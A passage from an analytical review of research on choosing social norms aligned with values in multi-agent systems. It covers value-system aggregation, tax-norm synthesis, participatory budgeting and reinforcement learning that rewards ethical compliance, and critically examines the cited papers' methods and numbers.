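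The problem extends beyond Serramià's work. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) write that the field still lacks measures of how far norms promote or demote values. They call for group-level measures that account for the difference between minority and majority values.

Serramia and colleagues name three limitations of their approach. They call it "inherently utilitarian", which raises the familiar worries that nobody can quantify how good a norm is for a value and that promoting values may not be all that matters. It also assumes that both the value system and the candidate norms are known. Where norms emerge from the agents' own behaviour, the method can measure how well those norms fit the values but cannot choose them.

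### Judging norms by where they lead

A rival definition, also from IIIA-CSIC, scores a norm by the states of the world it leads to rather than by judgements of actions. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) point out that Serramià's 2018 work takes a norm's support for a value as given. They describe the world as a set of states connected by actions. A value is a preference between states, which gives each pair a number from −1 to 1 for how much better or worse the second state is than the first. Norms change which states the agents can reach. A norm's alignment with a value is the average of these numbers over all the steps of all the paths possible under the norm. There are usually too many paths to list, so they sample them at random.

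As an example, Sierra and colleagues compare three tax rules in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players gain 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gains 9 and leaves the other with nothing. The rules are no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a graduated tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. One measure of equality uses the gap between the players' totals as a share of the richer player's total. The graduated tax can change this share, but a flat tax can't, because it reduces both totals in the same proportion.

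When one player always made the same move and the other moved at random, the graduated tax was the best aligned with this version of equality. When both moved at random, all three norms tied, because neither player tended to get ahead. So a norm's alignment depends on how the agents behave. The 2023 method rules this out by making promotion depend only on the action's judgements and the type of norm.

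Averaging changes gives a norm no credit for preserving a state that is already good. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the same definition and applies it to a self-driving car. A norm of always driving slowly keeps the car in a safe state and has an alignment of 0 with safety, while driving fast when it is safe has an alignment of −0.22. The order is right, but a norm that keeps everyone perfectly safe gets the same score as one that has no bearing on safety.

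Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, avoid this by scoring the state the society ends up in. They also tune the numbers in a fixed set of norms, such as tax rates and fines, whereas Serramià selects a subset of norms whose content is already fixed. Their simulated society has 200 agents, 10 of whom always try to evade taxes. The norms set the tax rate and the share of redistributed money for each of five wealth groups, the chance of catching an evader, and the fine. They define equality as a low Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and fairness as evaders ending up in the poorest group.

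In a longer study, *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) report that their best norms for equality had an alignment of 0.95 and their best norms for fairness had 0.93. The equality norms scored −0.28 on fairness because they let most of the evaders become the richest people in the society. The fairness norms still scored 0.60 on equality, but they made many honest taxpayers poorer too. When the search maximised the lower of the two alignments, it found norms that scored 0.74 on both. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) extends this tuning to several values at once, including incompatible ones, and to groups of agents with different values.

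It would be hard to discover from judgements of single actions that a tax code enriches evaders, because the effect comes from several norms working together. The main advantage of the state-based definition is that it captures such effects by evaluating the whole norm system. This is also why it takes a lot of computation. A system's alignment is generally not the sum of scores for its individual norms, so a binary integer program like Serramià's cannot maximise it. Montes and Sierra search with a genetic algorithm, which does not guarantee the best answer, and simulate 500 runs for each setting they try.

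Montes and Sierra describe their own approach as consequentialist, meaning that it judges norms by their results, and Serramià's earlier work as implicitly deontological, meaning that it does not. The contrast is less sharp than these labels suggest, because the earlier work also considers consequences. In the litter example, Serramià and colleagues treat kicking garbage as uncivil because the garbage could spill, block someone else's path or hurt them. The decision maker estimates these consequences and combines them into a single number, whereas Montes and Sierra estimate consequences with a simulation. Using a simulation is only an improvement if it is realistic, and theirs assumes that evaders keep trying to evade taxes regardless of the size of the fine or their chance of being caught.

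## Finding a society's values and getting agents to act on them

Serramià's methods for choosing norms start from a value system that a society has already agreed on and end when the decision maker enacts the norms. Some of his joint papers address how to merge many people's values into one value system beforehand and how to get an agent to comply with the norms afterward.

### Merging many value systems into one

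People can share a value and still judge actions differently by it. In Western countries, wearing black to a funeral shows respect, while many people in Asia wear white. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa, Serramià and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* to argue that a merging method has to cover people's judgements as well as their rankings.

Two tables of numbers represent each person's value system. The first contains judgements of performing and skipping actions, as in the 2023 method for scoring norms. The second compares the values in pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. An entry of 0.5 means indifference, and 0.75 for environmental protection over economic development means a moderate preference for the environment.

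The consensus is the table that lies closest to everybody's. For judgements and preferences separately, the method minimises

[ Σᵢ wᵢ Σₖ |xᵢₖ − sₖ|ᵖ ]^(1/p)

where xᵢₖ is person i's number in entry k, sₖ is the consensus number for that entry, and wᵢ is the person's weight. Mathematicians call this an ℓp-regression problem. The exponent p, which is at least 1, sets how much one large disagreement counts compared with several small ones. If three people weight a value at 0, 0 and 1, the consensus is:

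- 0 with p = 1, which gives the median;
- 1/3 with p = 2, which gives the mean;
- 1/2 with p = ∞, which makes the largest disagreement as small as possible.

The result changes gradually between these two values of p, and p = 3 gives about 0.41. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian because it minimises total disagreement, and p = ∞ egalitarian because it minimises the disagreement of whoever is furthest from the consensus. The egalitarian result doesn't depend on how many people hold each position. If 99 people chose 0 and one chose 1, it would still be 1/2, and the weights wᵢ would not change it.

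For any finite p, each entry of the consensus depends only on people's numbers for that entry. This makes the calculation easy, but with three or more values the consensus preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three people rank values as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. With p = 1 or p = 2, the consensus keeps all three majority preferences, so it contains no ranking that a norm selection method could use.

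Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, avoid the circle in one case study by merging people's positions in a ranking instead. Serramià did not co-write this extension. It uses a consultation in which residents of a Dutch municipality divided 100 points among six energy policies and gave reasons. A value's importance to a resident is the total points they gave to the policies for which that value matters to them. If a resident gives the first four policies 30, 40, 10 and 20 points, and self-determination matters to them only in the first two, self-determination scores 70.

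### A European consensus

The 2022 paper tests the method on 34 countries, using the same survey data as the adoption and divorce example. Each country counts as one "person", and the two values are again religion and permissiveness. The last column below shows the result of putting the published consensus into the 2023 formula for scoring norms.

| Weighting of countries | p | Preference for religion | Judgement of adoption (religion / permissiveness) | Score for permitting adoption |
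|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.288 / −0.054 | −0.17 |
| By population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 / 0.187 | 0.11 |
| Either | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.158 / −0.077 | −0.12 |

When countries are weighted by population and p is 1, large countries such as Germany and France make the consensus more permissive, and the norm method would permit adoption by same-sex couples. With the same survey data, raising p to ∞ or giving every country equal weight would lead to a ban.

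The label "egalitarian" for the last row is misleading. The preference of 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22), and the other 32 countries have no influence on it. The method favours countries with unusual opinions and gives no extra weight to same-sex couples, who would lose most from a ban.

Some of the published numbers are also arbitrary. With p = 1 and 34 equally weighted countries ranked by their values, any number between the 17th and 18th values fits equally well. For the preference for religion, those values are 0.48 (Lithuania) and 0.51 (Russia). Lera-Leri and colleagues report a very slight European preference for religion because the solver returned 0.504, but 0.49 would fit the data equally well and reverse the preference.

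With p = ∞, the formula depends only on the largest disagreement in the table, between Iceland (0.70) and Azerbaijan (−0.85) over adoption as judged by permissiveness. Every other consensus entry can take any value within 0.775 of every country's value. For example, the religious judgement of divorce, published as 0.029, could be anything from about −0.22 to 0.28. Solving each entry separately would remove this freedom.

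Lera-Leri and colleagues help decision makers choose p by calculating the value at which the consensus is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian extremes. This value differs between the judgement and preference tables. With population weights, the consensus at p = 2.5 is closer to the egalitarian result for judgements but slightly closer to the utilitarian one for preferences, so they recommend letting decision makers set p separately for each table.

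### Adding values to citizens' votes

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Turnout is normally between 1% and 15% of the voting population, so the winning projects may not suit the residents who did not vote. In *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*, presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2024, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023) add the government's values as a second criterion for choosing projects. They argue that an elected government indirectly represents the residents who did not take part.

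Every affordable set of projects has a total number of votes and a total alignment score. An algorithm finds the Pareto front, which contains the sets that cannot gain on one criterion without losing on the other. Two rules from bargaining theory then each pick a set from the front. The Nash rule picks the set with the highest product of votes and alignment. A modified Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the set that comes closest to reaching the same share of the maximum on both criteria.

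The group applied this to Barcelona's 2020–2023 process, in which about 40,000 people took part and the city divided €30 million among ten districts. They inferred the city's values from its spending. Social welfare received €403 million of the €2,066 million they counted, so they gave it a weight of 0.195. They treated a project as fully promoting a value if it belonged to the matching spending area, and otherwise as not promoting it at all. On average, the Nash rule's choices reached 98.3% of the maximum votes and 96.6% of the maximum alignment. In Warsaw's 2021 process, with 18 districts and a city-wide budget, the averages were 97.3% and 96.5%.

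The results for Barcelona's Sants district show where the improvement comes from.

| How the projects are chosen | Share of maximum votes | Share of maximum alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The city's actual procedure | 60.4% | 24% |
| Solver, votes only | 100% | 86.6% |
| Solver, Nash rule | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| Solver, modified Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | 90.1% | 95.2% |

The city funded projects in order of votes until the money ran out, and the top four used most of the €3.6 million. A solver that uses only votes drops an expensive sports project (€1.6 million) and funds many cheaper ones, which also raises alignment from 24% to 86.6%. Adding values under the Nash rule replaces only one project. Most of the gain therefore comes from better optimisation, which a city could adopt without any value system.

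Spending is also a poor measure of values. Healthcare gets a weight of 0.012, slightly less than sport, probably because the Catalan regional government pays for most healthcare. If a city neglects an area, its low spending there lowers the scores of citizens' proposals in that area, although correcting such neglect is one reason to ask citizens. The score also ignores the size of a project. Pedestrianising one street for €200,000 gets the same 0.195 as redeveloping a square for €1.3 million, so splitting a project raises its total. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge this effect and assume that none of the proposals can be meaningfully merged.

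### Objections to the merging method

In *Finding Our Moral Values* (2025), Víctor Abia Alonso, Serramià and Eduardo Alonso criticise the 2022 method, so Serramià is partly criticising his own work. Abia Alonso and Alonso are at City St George's, and the paper lists Serramià at IIIA-CSIC.

The three authors describe the budgeting study as showing that compromise solutions highly satisfy residents who did not take part. But the study did not measure those residents' satisfaction or survey their values. It used the government's spending instead. A merged value system based on residents' own answers would support the claim better, which is why the authors want better merging methods.

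Their main objection is that merged judgements may match nobody's. Some people think security requires gun control, and others think it requires carrying a gun. If both groups rank security first, the consensus will too, but its judgement of carrying guns may fall between theirs and represent neither group. They suggest treating "public security" and "personal security" as separate values, so that the groups disagree about how to rank values instead. The 2022 method also needs data on how each citizen understands each value, which governments rarely have. Its inventors did not say which uses it suits. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, a longer draft of the same paper, add that the method satisfies some classic social choice properties only in very special cases.

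Abia Alonso and colleagues also recommend p = 1 when people's values are similar, and p = ∞ when a minority needs special care, as with ramps for people who cannot use stairs. For budgets where richer residents are more likely to vote, they suggest a value in between. That suggestion seems mistaken, because raising p gives more influence to people with unusual values, who may not be poor. The weights wᵢ could correct for uneven turnout directly, as pollsters do when they weight a sample.

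Their most useful idea is "minimal decision divergence", which compares value systems by the decisions they lead to. In a participatory budget, each resident's value system implies a set of projects to fund, and the best consensus is the one whose set is as similar as possible to all of these. This addresses a weakness, since in the European data a fairly small change in the merged numbers turns a permission into a ban. In 2025 the idea was still a proposal without an algorithm.

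### Several agreements instead of one

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, object to seeking a single consensus, because in a divided population it may represent nobody and people have no way to reject it. Their method lets each person limit how far an agreement may move from their own value system. People whose value systems are within each other's limits become neighbours. Each person's value system then repeatedly moves towards those of their neighbours while being pulled back towards its starting point, and the link between two people breaks if their value systems end up too far apart. Each group that remains connected settles on its own value system.

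They tried this on 876 participants in the Dutch energy consultation. The strictest limits produced 45 groups, many with only one member, and looser limits produced 8, 3 and finally 1. With eight groups, the policy of becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands came first in one group and last in another, which a single consensus would hide. The European data split into a mostly western group and a mostly eastern one that also included Italy and Portugal. (The paper attributes the more favourable judgements of adoption and divorce to the more religious group, but the national figures suggest that the labels are swapped.)

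Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people's utilities were substantially higher than with the 2022 method. They define utility by the squared distance between a person's value system and the agreement. Some improvement is therefore almost guaranteed, because an agreement can fit the members of a smaller group more closely, and one group per person would give a perfect score. They also say that the limits implement minimal decision divergence, but the limits restrict distances between value systems, not between decisions.

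Separate agreements help when a government can treat the groups separately, for example with different energy policies in different areas, but they help less when a norm has to bind everyone. An airport cannot require passports only from travellers whose group agreed to it, so someone still has to choose between the groups' agreements or merge them.

A device that serves one person avoids this problem. In his work at King's College London, Serramià and colleagues expressed smart-device users' privacy preferences as norms and predicted them from the preferences of other users, so each user could have a different set of norms.

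### Making compliance pay

Even if a society has settled its values and enacted the right norms, an agent that pursues only its own task may break those norms. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) address this problem for agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, they turn a moral value into a second reward, so that the agent collects the most total reward by behaving ethically.

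A moral value here consists of some norms and a rating of actions from −1 to 1. The agent loses 1 point whenever it breaks a norm and gains an action's rating if the action is praiseworthy. It trains on

R₀ + w × (R_N + R_E)

where R₀ is the reward for its own task, R_N is the sum of the penalties and R_E is the praise. The method looks for the smallest w that works. It calculates all the policies (complete plans of behaviour) that are best for some positive w, takes the two with the most ethical reward, and finds the w above which the most ethical one wins.

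They test this on another version of the litter game. The agent can push the garbage aside, possibly hitting another agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. A norm forbids hitting the other agent, and using the bin earns praise. The most ethical policy is worth 0.59 for the agent's own task and 0.24 ethically. The runner-up, which obeys the norm but does not always use the bin, is worth 1.43 and 0.12. The ethical policy wins when 0.59 + 0.24w is larger than 1.43 + 0.12w, which means w above 7. After 5,000 rounds of training, the agent took the garbage to the bin. (The paper gives the weight as 7.1 in one place and 0.71 in another. The smaller figure would only work if the ethical rewards were ten times larger.)

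Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a suitable w always exists if the environment is finite and some policy both obeys every norm and earns as much praise as possible. An agent that finds an optimal policy will then behave ethically by their definition. The proof is sound, but the result depends heavily on that definition. If the agent could repeatedly drop garbage and bin it again, it would earn praise each time, and this could count as the ethical policy unless a norm forbade littering. The guarantee also requires the agent to find an optimal policy, which is easy in a small grid and much harder in a realistic environment. The test involved one learning agent and one value. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), which Serramià did not co-author, extends the approach to several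 values.

The larger limitation is that the designer has to control the agent's rewards. A society would still need monitoring and real penalties for agents that somebody else built. The 2022 paper also doesn't take its norms from a norm selection program. It mentions Serramià's earlier work only as a promising way to handle conflicting norms in future. Combining the two seems straightforward in principle, since a solver could choose the norms and the learning method could attach penalties to them.

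### Norms beside learning from people

Most work on aligning AI with human values relies on learning from people instead of listing norms. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes people's behavior and infers their goals. Developers commonly train chatbots by having people compare pairs of answers, then making the preferred kind more likely.

Learning from behaviour and learning from preferences both need a lot of data, but neither needs an explicit theory of values, which is a large advantage in open-ended tasks. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that learning from behaviour picks up people's habits, which may be unethical. If most people kick litter aside, the agent will too. They also point out that the agent has no explicit moral rule that anyone can inspect, which matters for absolute requirements, such as that a robot sent to buy something must never steal it. Learning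 from preferences has a related weakness, because raters reward answers that look good to them. It also has the merging problem, since a system trained on the pooled ratings of people who disagree combines their values, usually without anybody choosing how.

Norm selection makes those choices visible. A citizen can see that a norm was chosen because safety ranked above free movement, and can dispute the ranking. But someone first has to list the actions, norms and values and rate how they relate, so the method doesn't help in situations nobody listed. It also does not determine whether an agent will comply, a central worry for people concerned about highly capable AI. Norm selection therefore mainly addresses the question of what AI systems should be aligned with. It could supply rules to systems that learn from people, but it is not a substitute for training them.

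Serramià's methods seem well suited to agents built on language models, since a designer can give these agents norms in plain language. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use the methods this way. They would need a manageable list of the actions to regulate, and an agent that can write and run its own code has far too many possible actions to list. A designer could still use the methods for a narrower choice, such as which of fifty proposed rules about customer data a company's agents should follow.
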